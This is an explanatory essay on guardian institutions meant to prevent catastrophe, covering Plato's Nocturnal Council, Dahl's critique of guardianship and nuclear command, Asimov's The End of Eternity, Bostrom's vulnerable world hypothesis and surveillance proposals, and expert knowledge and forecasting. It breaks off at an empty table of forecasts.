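# Guardian institutions against catastrophe: lock-in, legitimacy and oversight

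## What is a guardian institution, and where does the idea come from?

A guardian institution is a body that has the power to prevent catastrophes and that the people it protects can neither remove nor correct. It may also be permanent, and it may be hidden from those people. No known institution has all these features, though a hidden one could exist undetected. Philosophers have argued about similar institutions since Plato, and they took up the argument again in the twentieth century, when nuclear weapons made the survival of whole populations depend on the judgement of a few officials.

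The catastrophes that matter most in this debate are existential ones, which kill humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. These include a lasting dystopia, in which people survive but their world can never get much better. A guardian institution could therefore cause an existential catastrophe by creating such a dystopia itself, as well as fail to prevent one.

### Four features that vary separately

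How close a body comes to the pure case depends on its mandate to prevent catastrophe, its power to compel people or steer events, its permanence, and its insulation from the people it governs. Insulation ranges from independence, where politicians cannot give the body daily orders, to complete secrecy. The four examples below differ widely in these respects. The first two are real, the third is a proposal, and the fourth is fictional.

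| | Mandate | Power | Permanence | Insulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank | Partial: stable prices, often a stable financial system | Sets interest rates, lends in a crisis | Lasts as long as the law behind it | Independent, but works largely in the open |
| Nuclear command | Deterring nuclear attack | Can start a war that ends a civilisation | Lasts as long as the state keeps the weapons | Secret plans under a political leader |
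| World risk authority | Any threat to humanity | Could inspect and stop dangerous work in every country | Probably indefinite, since the dangers do not expire | Public, but beyond the reach of any one electorate |
| Hidden order | Any threat to humanity | Steers events without giving orders | Nobody outside can end it | Complete |

An institution can have some of these features without the others. A Roman dictator had enormous power for a term of six months, while a modern constitutional monarch serves for life without facing election and decides almost nothing. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank are both central banks and do similar work from day to day, but the European Central Bank would be much harder for the people who live under it to correct. The United States Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve's mandate by ordinary legislation, while changing the European Central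 Bank's mandate means amending treaties that every member state has to ratify.

A world risk authority would have more power than either, because it could overrule governments. The closest existing institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects nuclear sites under agreements that states sign and can leave.

An institution's permanence depends more on how hard it is to undo than on the terms of its charter. Lock-in is a state in which an institution or a set of values has become extremely hard to change for a very long time. A body with a ten-year charter could still cause lock-in if it decides on its own renewal. Insulation also weakens accountability, which is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. A central bank governor who answers questions before a parliamentary committee is explaining decisions, but the committee's power to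 act on a bad answer varies from country to country.

### Authority on loan and authority given away

The American political scientist Robert Dahl used the term guardianship for rule by a minority said to have superior knowledge and virtue. Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, spent one chapter on the idea and another on criticising it. The most important distinction for defining a guardian institution comes from *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture he gave in Santiago while Chile was under military rule. Dahl pointed out that the theory of guardianship asks people to alienate their authority, which means giving it away permanently, whereas they could take back authority they had only delegated, even if they had delegated all of it. Once they alienate it, they have no legal or constitutional way to recover it, and their only recourse is revolution.

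People can rely on experts without being ruled by them if they keep the power to remove them. For example, people who let engineers write the safety rules for bridges can still replace the engineers or throw out the rules. If the engineers could refuse to leave, they would be ruling those people, even if the bridges were good.

A harder case falls between delegation and guardianship. Citizens may keep every legal right to take a power back but know too little to say on what terms they can safely delegate it. Dahl wrote in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, his English book on the same subject, that they have then lost control in practice, and "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship" (quoted in an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus). He thought this had happened with American nuclear policy. In Santiago he was milder, and counted the officials who decide on nuclear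 weapons as holders of delegated authority, since they are formally, and to some extent really, under political control. Both descriptions can be true at once, because the law may let citizens take a power back when none of them is in a position to do so.

The lecture's account of the "Football" suggests how thin the formal link can get. The Football is the locked case with the coded messages that a President needs to order a nuclear launch. The official in charge of it from the Johnson administration to the Carter administration later wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had briefed any President on changes to its contents, although they changed constantly. No President could open the case, because only junior officers, aides and the head of the White House Military Office had the combination. This is one man's memoir of a period long past, but it describes an elected leader who had the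 authority to order a launch but lacked the means to do it alone.

A guardian's right to its position is a separate matter from whether anyone can remove it. Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the power to rule or the good results of ruling. In *The Very Idea of Popular Sovereignty*, Morris makes a related distinction between authority and force. A genuine authority gives its subjects reasons to act by issuing directives, and force does not become authority merely because it is justified. A robber with a gun has power over a bank clerk but no authority, even if the robber means to spend the money on vaccines.

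### From Plato to the vanguard party

Plato's *Republic* describes an ideal city, Callipolis, with a large working class, an educated military class and a few philosophers who rule. The two upper classes are the guardians. They hold everything in common, including children, which removes one obvious motive for capture (the diversion of an institution to serve its staff, a faction or an outside interest). The philosophers' power is absolute, as Nicholas Baima explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*, and it rests on knowledge that the other citizens lack. Plato also proposed a founding myth, the "noble lie", for the whole city to believe, including the rulers if possible. The guardians' purpose is to make the city just, which is much broader than preventing disaster.

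Plato's last dialogue, the *Laws*, comes closer to the modern idea. Its speakers draw up a constitution for Magnesia, an imaginary colony of 5,040 households on Crete, and finish with a Nocturnal Council responsible for the state's survival. The main speaker, an unnamed Athenian, calls the council an "anchor for the whole State" (R. G. Bury's 1926 translation). Its members include the ten senior guardians of the law, citizens who have won the award of merit, and inspectors who have travelled abroad to study other cities' laws. Each of them brings a younger colleague of at least thirty. The younger members watch the city and report what they see to the older ones, who do the reasoning. The council meets between dawn and sunrise, when people have the fewest other duties. It is not a secret body, despite its name, and must conceal only the names of young candidates it has turned down.

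The Athenian argues for it by analogy with a pilot, who knows what he is trying to do for a ship, and a doctor, who knows the same for a body. If no one in a state knows the aim of the whole, he says, the state will act at random. Some of its members must therefore know that aim and watch for threats and opportunities with it in mind.

This is quite a good argument for having a council, but it does not settle how much power the council needs, and the text gives conflicting evidence on that. The Athenian declines to write laws for the council in advance and says that once it exists, its members "must themselves ordain what authority they should possess". A little later he says that the founders must hand over the state to it. Read literally, that is alienated authority. Yet much of the dialogue warns against unrestricted power, as Baima notes, and Magnesia has a board of "scrutineers" who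 audit and punish officials, and whom an aggrieved official can put on trial. The scholar Glenn Morrow took the council to be a centre of study that had no legal powers and exercised influence through its members' standing. Verlinsky describes this as the prevailing interpretation but argues against it. The Athenian acknowledges the risk, comparing the founding of the council to staking the whole constitution on a throw of the dice that could come up three sixes or three aces.

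Dahl notes that Confucius taught a similar doctrine of rule by the virtuous a century before Plato, and that it became deeply established in China and neighbouring countries. The *Analects* compares the virtuous ruler to the pole star, which keeps its place while the other stars turn around it. Later Confucians held that a ruler who lost his virtue also lost the mandate of Heaven, and the modern Chinese word for revolution, *geming*, literally means changing that mandate. This tradition, too, therefore had an answer to the bad guardian, the drastic one that Dahl names.

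Lenin's doctrine of the vanguard party also bases a claim to power on special knowledge, in this case knowledge of the laws of history. In Marxist theory, the state would eventually wither away, but the Soviet party held power for some seventy years. This is a good reason not to judge how permanent an institution will be by its own account of itself.

Many corrupt, brutal and inept regimes have used these arguments as a pretext. Dahl did not treat this as a refutation, because democratic ideas would fail the same test. His logic is right, but a record of abuse is still evidence of what tends to happen when people try an idea. Dahl used it that way later in the lecture, alongside his doubts about whether guardians would know enough.

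### A guardian nobody can see

All of these guardians rule in public. The best thought experiment about guardians who rule unseen is Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* (1955). Eternity is an organisation outside time, with outposts in every century from the twenty-seventh onwards. Its members, the Eternals, age and die like anyone else, but they travel through history and change it. Laz (2012), in *The End of Eternity*, describes how they divide the work. Observers gather facts about a century, Sociologists profile it, and Life-Plotters follow individual lives through different possible histories. Officials called Computers then decide whether to intervene, and a Technician makes the change.

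The Eternals' rule is to get the greatest desired effect from the smallest possible change. According to Lesser's *Unearthly Powers*, a Technician may move a container from one shelf to another or arrange a crash that kills a dozen people. The University of Sydney's *The End of Eternity (again)* (2023), a review that likens the hero to one of Plato's philosopher-kings, describes one such change. A scientist reaches for a jar and misses it because someone has moved it. The fraction of a second lost alters the result of an experiment, and history then takes a direction the Eternals prefer.

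People throughout history know that the Eternals exist, but believe that they only run trade between the centuries. An institution can evidently operate openly while hiding its real function, and this seems more believable than an order nobody has heard of. The secrecy also makes accountability impossible, since nobody can demand an explanation for a decision they do not know about. The Eternals also lack authority in Morris's sense, because they issue no directives to the people whose lives they change, so those people never get the chance to obey or refuse. When one outsider, Noÿs Lambent, learns the truth and asks what right the Eternals have, the hero, a Technician called Andrew Harlan, answers that it is for humanity's good, and feels sorry for her limited outlook.

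Eternity causes the damage by making history safer. According to Walton's *Time Control* (2010), the novel's point is that people with the power to change things, however benevolent, will change them cautiously, to make things safer. Each edit removes some danger and is defensible on its own, but over thousands of centuries the edits also remove whatever depends on people taking risks, and space flight dies out every time. Noÿs turns out to come from a distant future whose people want Eternity gone for this reason. Asimov puts the objection this way in a passage that Quotewise reprints: "In ironing out the disasters of Reality, Eternity rules out the triumphs as well". On the definition given earlier, Eternity protects humanity from one existential catastrophe, nuclear war, but gradually brings about another that no Eternal ever chose, in which everyone is comfortable but most of what humanity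 might have become is lost.

Asimov wrote the story so that Eternity would be condemned. Noÿs's people can look into alternative futures, so she can tell Harlan what humanity lost because of Eternity, but nobody can see how history would have gone without a real institution. Asimov's belief that danger brings out the best in people is also open to doubt, since many dangers kill them. The mechanism he describes is more convincing than the plot, because a body that judges each decision by the harm it might prevent does not count the discoveries that never happen as a result.

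At the end, Harlan has to choose between a safe, shrinking Earth and a future that, as Lehman (2019) describes it in *The End of Eternity by Isaac Asimov*, holds both unlimited exploration and the possibility of nuclear annihilation. He chooses the second, and Eternity ceases ever to have existed. He and Noÿs make this choice for all of humanity without asking anyone, much as the Eternals had always done.

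Real disputes about guardian institutions involve the same choice, but with far less information. The one strong reason to want such protection is that some disasters allow no second attempt, since people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it. There are several reasons to fear the protector. It may know less than it thinks, or have no right to rule even if it rules well. It may also come to serve itself in secret, and by the time anyone finds out, it may be impossible to undo. Dahl judged that an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people, while an imperfect authoritarian regime is an abomination. His comparison assumes that the people are still alive under either one, which a defender of guardian institutions would question.

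## Why might the risk of catastrophe call for one?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gave the most detailed argument that people may not survive without much stronger government than they have now. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks luck explains why nobody has drawn one yet. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

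Bostrom illustrates the danger by imagining that nuclear weapons were easy to make. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his scenario, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have asked colleagues to stop publishing, but few would have listened without a reason, and giving one would have spread the secret. If a government had banned physics research, every excluded student would have tried to guess why. Once the method was out, even in what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, states would have had to confiscate glass and batteries and search people's homes.

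The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The world is in that condition today, and it has three features. States cannot police reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone abhors. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when their vital security is at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many actors are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

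Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from some disasters of that size, so this is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. He regards whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

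### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type 1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is more destructive. A bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not qualify, because most cities would survive, but a pathogen that took the same effort would if a single release could kill billions.

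In a Type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors have the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. Nuclear submarines helped to stabilise the Cold War because neither side could expect to destroy the other's submarines in a first attack. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, submarines would have been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might then have escaped almost unharmed, and fear of being attacked first could have been enough to start a war.

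Type 2b covers harm that many people each do in small amounts. His example is "worse global warming", a scenario in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees. No single driver or factory owner could cause this, but each would have a reason to keep contributing to it.

A Type 0 vulnerability is an accident that even well-coordinated people would cause, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment sets off a reaction that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. American scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen. They had wrongly assumed that one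 of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion.

### Why milder remedies fall short

Stopping technological development would require ending invention almost everywhere, and Bostrom would count the resulting stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This gains time, but it does not remove the danger where attack keeps its advantage over defence no matter how far both advance.

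Changing people's motives could help when the dangerous actors are a few governments. It would do much less about a Type 1 vulnerability, where Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to cause devastation with a new technology, and the number might be anywhere from one to thousands. Halving the residual helps only if the original number of people would be enough and half that number would not. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so the risk falls by 10 per cent if the uncertainty is spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, and by 5 per cent if it is spread over six.

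Deterrence fails because some people would cause a catastrophe even if they were certain to be caught. Controls on materials work for plutonium but would not work for a weapon made from something as common as glass. Censoring a discovery cannot stop someone else from making it.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this undeterrable group. That is a guess, and the size of the danger depends heavily on it. In a world of eight billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them could destroy a city and police stopped 99 per cent of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. If police stopped 99.9 per cent, eight would be. At a million deaths a city, the loss of 80 would kill about as many people as the Second World War. Hardly anyone would call that tolerable, though it is well short of Bostrom's own threshold for devastation.

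If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions of people, the police would have to stop every attempt to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that one person in a million worldwide, or about 8,000 people, cannot be deterred, that each makes one attempt, and that the police have a 99.99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^8000, or about 55 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. If only one person in a billion cannot be deterred, there would be eight attempts, and the same police would leave a risk of less than 0.1 per cent.

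### Watching individuals and restraining states

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to deal with black balls would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with microphones and multidirectional cameras. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He calculates that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring everybody would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumption, not a cost estimate, but he expects that falling prices may soon make something like this system affordable.

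False alarms could be a bigger problem than the expense. If software searching for 8,000 plotters wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag eight million innocent people. Bostrom expects that after "easy nukes" had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, and even this would require cutting the software's error rate to a tenth.

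Policing citizens does not restrain governments. To prevent a safe first strike, a global authority could order states to dismantle all their nuclear weapons and then inspect as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep an arsenal of its own. The authority would also have to deal with any state that refused to monitor its citizens, even one whose constitution protected their privacy, if a pathogen released there could kill billions of people elsewhere. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower would be enough if it were so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. His argument comes closest to justifying a guardian institution here, because people in the other countries could neither remove nor correct that superpower.

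He also argues that these powers may have to exist before anyone can show they are needed. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, leaving days or even hours to respond. States could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but the next government might switch it on for its own purposes.

Bostrom leaves out most of the downsides because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. He mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority hunt down people with unpopular beliefs. He adds that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. He offers the vulnerable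 world hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and governance, a reason that gets stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not judge whether this reason outweighs the reasons against them.

### Rival states and a single authority

An earlier note, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), makes a more general case for central authority. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton can solve coordination problems that may defeat independent states. For example, two rivals might both prefer that neither built a certain weapon, yet each builds it for fear that the other will. A singleton could stop both. Bostrom thinks it might also prevent a wasteful race to colonise space, or stop one group from using a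 decisive technological lead against everybody else.

The Cold War is good evidence for this argument. Both sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons. He also cites a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out ozone-destroying chemicals without a world government to force them. That problem was easier, because industry could find substitutes and a country that cheated gained no military advantage. The case for a singleton is therefore strongest where one secret violation could decide a war.

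The drawback of a singleton, as Bostrom puts it, is that "All the eggs are in one basket." When a single state stagnates, other states may overtake it, some of its people can leave, and the rest can see that life is better elsewhere. Under a bad singleton, none of this could happen because there would be no other states. A singleton need not be a guardian institution, however. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, and its voters could remove their leaders even though no outside power could overthrow it. At the other extreme, he imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and is almost undetectable in everyday life.

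### Politics and impatience

Even a country with no rivals might neglect prevention. Many of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot vote, and voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster. Markets do not make up for this, because safety is roughly a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that markets undersupply such goods.

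In a 1979 book, the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas rewrote Kant's categorical imperative as a duty to make sure that our actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life", according to transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023), an essay on the book of the same name. Jonas doubted that liberal democracies would accept the austerity this might demand. He raised the possibility that an ecological crisis would require a benign tyranny, and perhaps a deception like Plato's noble lie to win people over to it.

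Scholars disagree about how literally to take Jonas. *Hans Jonas’ Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization*, a critical study, treats his ethics as inseparable from paternalism and as leading to a defence of total governmental control. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’*, reads the remarks as a warning meant to make tyranny unnecessary by frightening people into changing by choice before events force them to. He also reports the philosopher Marianna Gensabella Furnari's objection that the noble lie contradicts itself, because it uses coercion to impose a responsibility that ought to arise from freedom. On either reading, Jonas gives little reason to expect that a tyrant would stay well-intentioned.

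*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses an economic model to give a different explanation of why people invest too little in survival. In the model, people who come to believe that extinction is more likely become less willing to invest for the long term, including in preventing extinction. This is because people value the future less when they may not live to see it. Someone who cares about their descendants can partly make up for their own death by having children, but nobody can make up for human extinction in that way. In the simplest version, where the population is constant and people care about their descendants as much as themselves, the weight they give each year is 1 − M times the weight they give the year before, where M is the yearly risk of extinction they believe in. If they put M at 0.1 per cent, they give a benefit a hundred years away about 90 per cent of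 the weight of the same benefit now. If they put M at 1 per cent, they give it about 37 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for measures that people believe will reduce the risk. The exception is large because, with constant consumption, their formula makes the expected future worth 1/M years of present life. A measure that permanently halved a 1 per cent risk would therefore raise that value from 100 years to 200, and people who trusted it would have reason to pay a great deal for it. The paradox matters more for projects whose benefits come late or that people doubt will work.

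The model also only weakly supports guardians in particular. It is theoretical and does not study how people behave. In addition, a benevolent planner acting for all humanity discounts the future by the same factor of 1 − M, so replacing voters with one would not remove this source of impatience. Growiec and Prettner recommend institutions that build farsightedness into collective decisions, such as binding treaties on weapons and international carbon pricing. States can commit to these without giving power to a body they cannot remove.

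### Doubts about the premises

Nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the ordinary way, because it concerns all the technologies that people might ever invent. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under present conditions. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it. To show how a danger could stay hidden, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain thinly coated in magnesium oxide. Fire would be unknown there. Once the inhabitants knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, one of them could set the sands alight, and the fire would keep burning with oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry. The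 example is a reason not to rule out the vulnerable world hypothesis, because it shows that such a world is conceivable, but it is not evidence of how likely Earth is to be one.

Several critics question how many people would use a black ball. Catherine Brewer's *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022) concludes that ubiquitous surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. Terrorists who want mass destruction as a means to a political end may settle for something else. Nobody can bargain with people who want it for its own sake, but there are far fewer of them, and only those with the necessary knowledge and materials are a threat. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed. Its failure is reassuring about the present, but less so about a Type 1 vulnerability, in which the weapon has by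 definition become easy to make.

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that wide and fast technological progress can itself lower the risk, because some inventions neutralise others. For example, cheap vaccines and good protective equipment might defeat an engineered virus. Faster progress could then shorten the time between a weapon and its antidote. But an antidote doesn't protect anyone until people have made and distributed it, and defenders may need vaccines everywhere against a virus that an attacker needs to use only once. Nobody knows whether every cheap weapon has an affordable defence that can arrive in time, and the dispute depends on the answer.

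Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and that totalitarianism drives people into it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. As surveillance became oppressive, it could radicalise more people, and states would respond with more surveillance. A system that stopped 99.9 per cent of attackers but made them ten times as numerous would let through as many as one that stopped 99 per cent without adding to their number. The novel is not evidence that surveillance would create attackers on this scale, but Bostrom's argument depends on the effect being small.

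Ćirković would rather start by mapping possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that people could find the black balls and avoid them. But a good map would also guide anyone who wanted a black ball. Nielsen describes how the American weapons designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer that a crude atomic bomb could be very simple, but refused to explain how. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design.

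The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Tabarrok goes further and argues that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk. These objections weaken the case for the Panopticon, even leaving aside whether permanent misrule would be worse than the danger it removed. The Panopticon would cause certain and enormous harm to prevent a danger of unknown probability, and it might not work. The objections are weaker against better prevention in general, which is worth having even if the hypothesis is probably false.

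### Capable prevention and unaccountable power

If the hypothesis is true, somebody must be able to stop acts of mass destruction very reliably, but it does not follow that the public must lose the power to remove whoever does the stopping. Bostrom sketches some safeguards. Under what he calls structured transparency, the surveillance system would run only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official would see only the information they needed. In another version, software sends an anonymised recording of suspicious behaviour to a hundred randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the identifiable recording only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves investigation. Such checks take time, which would be a serious weakness against an attack that took minutes, but less of one against a plot that took weeks.

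Nielsen addresses the same problem, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance": very strong guarantees that surveillance will suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are now. He has no design for it and is extremely hesitant about a regime like the Panopticon. But he is encouraged that most surveillance systems have had so little outside oversight, because designers have hardly tried some obvious improvements.

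A preventive body may still need shielding from everyday politics, because it may be unable to explain a ban without revealing the danger, and because voters may decide after many quiet years that it is a waste of money. These are reasons to keep some facts secret and protect the body's budget, but they are much weaker reasons to make its officials impossible to remove. Bostrom's argument concerns acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, so the public and the officials already agree about what to prevent. They are more likely to disagree about how many innocent people the state may watch or imprison to prevent it, and those people have the most to lose if they cannot remove an official who gets it wrong.

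## Would guardians know better than the people they protect?

People might accept officials they could not remove if those officials made far fewer mistakes than the public would. One reason to think they would is that catastrophic risks are highly technical. Deciding whether an altered virus could spread through the air takes years of training that almost no voter has. Voters also have little incentive to study such questions, since one vote hardly ever changes a result. In medicine, people already trust experts with their lives and don't expect to vote on the right dose of a drug.

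The philosopher Fabienne Peter gives the example of a town considering a new bridge, where the decision depends only on whether the bridge would be stable. The town engineer can work this out and concludes that it would be. A vote would be pointless, and dangerous if the voters got it wrong. In *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, Hannon explains the dilemma Peter draws from such cases. If the town defers to someone who knows the answer, it is not deciding democratically, but if it insists on voting, it cannot defend the vote as a way of finding the answer.

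### The case for epistocracy

The American philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. According to Georgetown University's page on his 2016 book *Against Democracy*, he argues that citizens have a right to competent government just as defendants have a right to a fair trial. A Cato Institute review of the book compares voters to doctors, who must prove their competence before they may practise. Citizens might have to pass an exam, such as the civics part of the American citizenship test, before they could vote or cast extra votes. Another possibility is an "epistocratic council" that could veto any democratic decision.

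A voting exam is much weaker than guardianship, because the people who passed could still remove the government. The council is closer to guardianship, but it could only block decisions, such as a government's approval of a reckless experiment. It could not send inspectors to a laboratory.

Brennan accepts that knowing better does not by itself give anyone a right to command. A nutritionist, for example, may not force a diet on people, even one that would do them good. He relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet" (passage reprinted in Econlib's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*), which holds that when some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies not giving them authority over others. So he only has to show that many voters are bad at politics, which is much easier than showing that experts have a right to rule. But the same test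 applies to experts, and a brilliant virologist who was incompetent at weighing liberty against safety would fail it too.

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan calls universal suffrage unjust because it lets incompetent people decide, and restricted suffrage unjust because reasonable people could reject the grounds for exclusion. He thinks restricted suffrage is the lesser injustice and would probably have better results, "though we do not know for sure". His case also requires bias to be concentrated among the uninformed, but the psychological studies he cites find it in almost everyone, including elites and experts.

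### What nuclear planners did not know

Dahl tested the idea of guardianship on nuclear weapons because he thought hardly any other policy gave it better support. He replied to the case for guardianship in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and in a Santiago lecture adapted from it, beginning with moral questions that planners cannot avoid. They include whether it is ever right to start a nuclear war, or to threaten one in order to prevent one, and whether it is right to retaliate if deterrence fails and retaliation would save nobody. American Catholic bishops had raised such questions in a 1983 pastoral letter, and even their harshest critics agreed that answering them required moral as well as technical judgement.

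Technical and moral judgement are hard to separate. Choosing only military targets, for example, does not necessarily spare civilians. When the German defence ministry tried it in a war game in 1962, the simulated death toll was between 10 and 15 million. Dahl saw no reason to think that nuclear planners were especially good at moral judgement, and he suspected that their work might blunt it.

A defender of guardianship could reply that the state should train people in both moral and technical understanding. Dahl doubted that anyone could master enough. He argued that becoming an expert today means specialising in one thing and remaining ignorant of others, and that no art or science unites moral and technical understanding as Plato imagined. As a test, he suggested that anyone who thinks their own discipline does should set out their policies in a dozen fields and have experts in each field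 examine them.

Experts also rely on assumptions about how the world works that no science has established. When American planners decided to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target, critics used common sense to predict that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder. Both happened, and by the time Dahl was writing, the Pentagon was proposing that both sides go back to missiles with a single warhead. Dahl's second example was the warning centre of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. As late as 1982 it had no reliable emergency power supply, and it takes no expertise to see why that matters. His third example was the Football, the presidential briefcase, which no President could open.

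These cases are good evidence that specialists can overlook obvious things, but weaker evidence that the public would have done better. Voters did not spot the problem with NORAD's power supply, and some critics of multiple warheads were weapons scientists themselves. The cases support letting outsiders examine a plan and object to it. A guardian institution could invite such criticism, but it could also ignore the criticism without losing power.

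Dahl added that insulated rulers may become less well informed than other people. He thought authoritarian regimes were prone to blunders partly because subordinates distort what they report to rulers who have so much power over them. Guardians might start out better informed than the public and gradually lose that advantage.

### Choices with no expert answer

Even guardians with perfect technical knowledge would still have to make choices about risk. Dahl used an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, so comparing the averages does not show which is better. When Kahneman and Tversky presented this choice to people, 72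 per cent chose the certain rescue.

Kahneman and Tversky then gave another group the same choice in terms of deaths. Under one option, 400 people would certainly die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. This time 78 per cent chose the gamble. The reversal was as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones. If guardians were equally susceptible, an adviser could change their policy by writing about lives lost instead of lives saved.

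Real decisions are harder, because nobody knows the probabilities and the options often trade one value against another. Dahl imagined two nuclear strategies. The first is more likely to prevent war, but if war came it would kill nearly every American. The second is less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. If the chance of war is 5 per cent under the first and 20 per cent under the second, expected deaths are about 5 per cent of the population under both. Someone who thinks the end of a whole people is worse than the sum of its deaths would choose the second, and someone who most wants to avoid any nuclear war would choose the first. A physicist could improve the estimates, but has no special authority on which of these people is right.

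### How well experts forecast

Guardians would also have to judge which catastrophes are likely. Dahl cited the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who reviewed many studies in 1980 and found none showing that expertise gave forecasters an important advantage. The evidence on catastrophic risks in particular is now much better.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. They made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other, and those who did well earned money. Because forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, the rewards on long-range questions were based partly on how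 well people predicted other participants' answers.

The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and its later account of the AI results. A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
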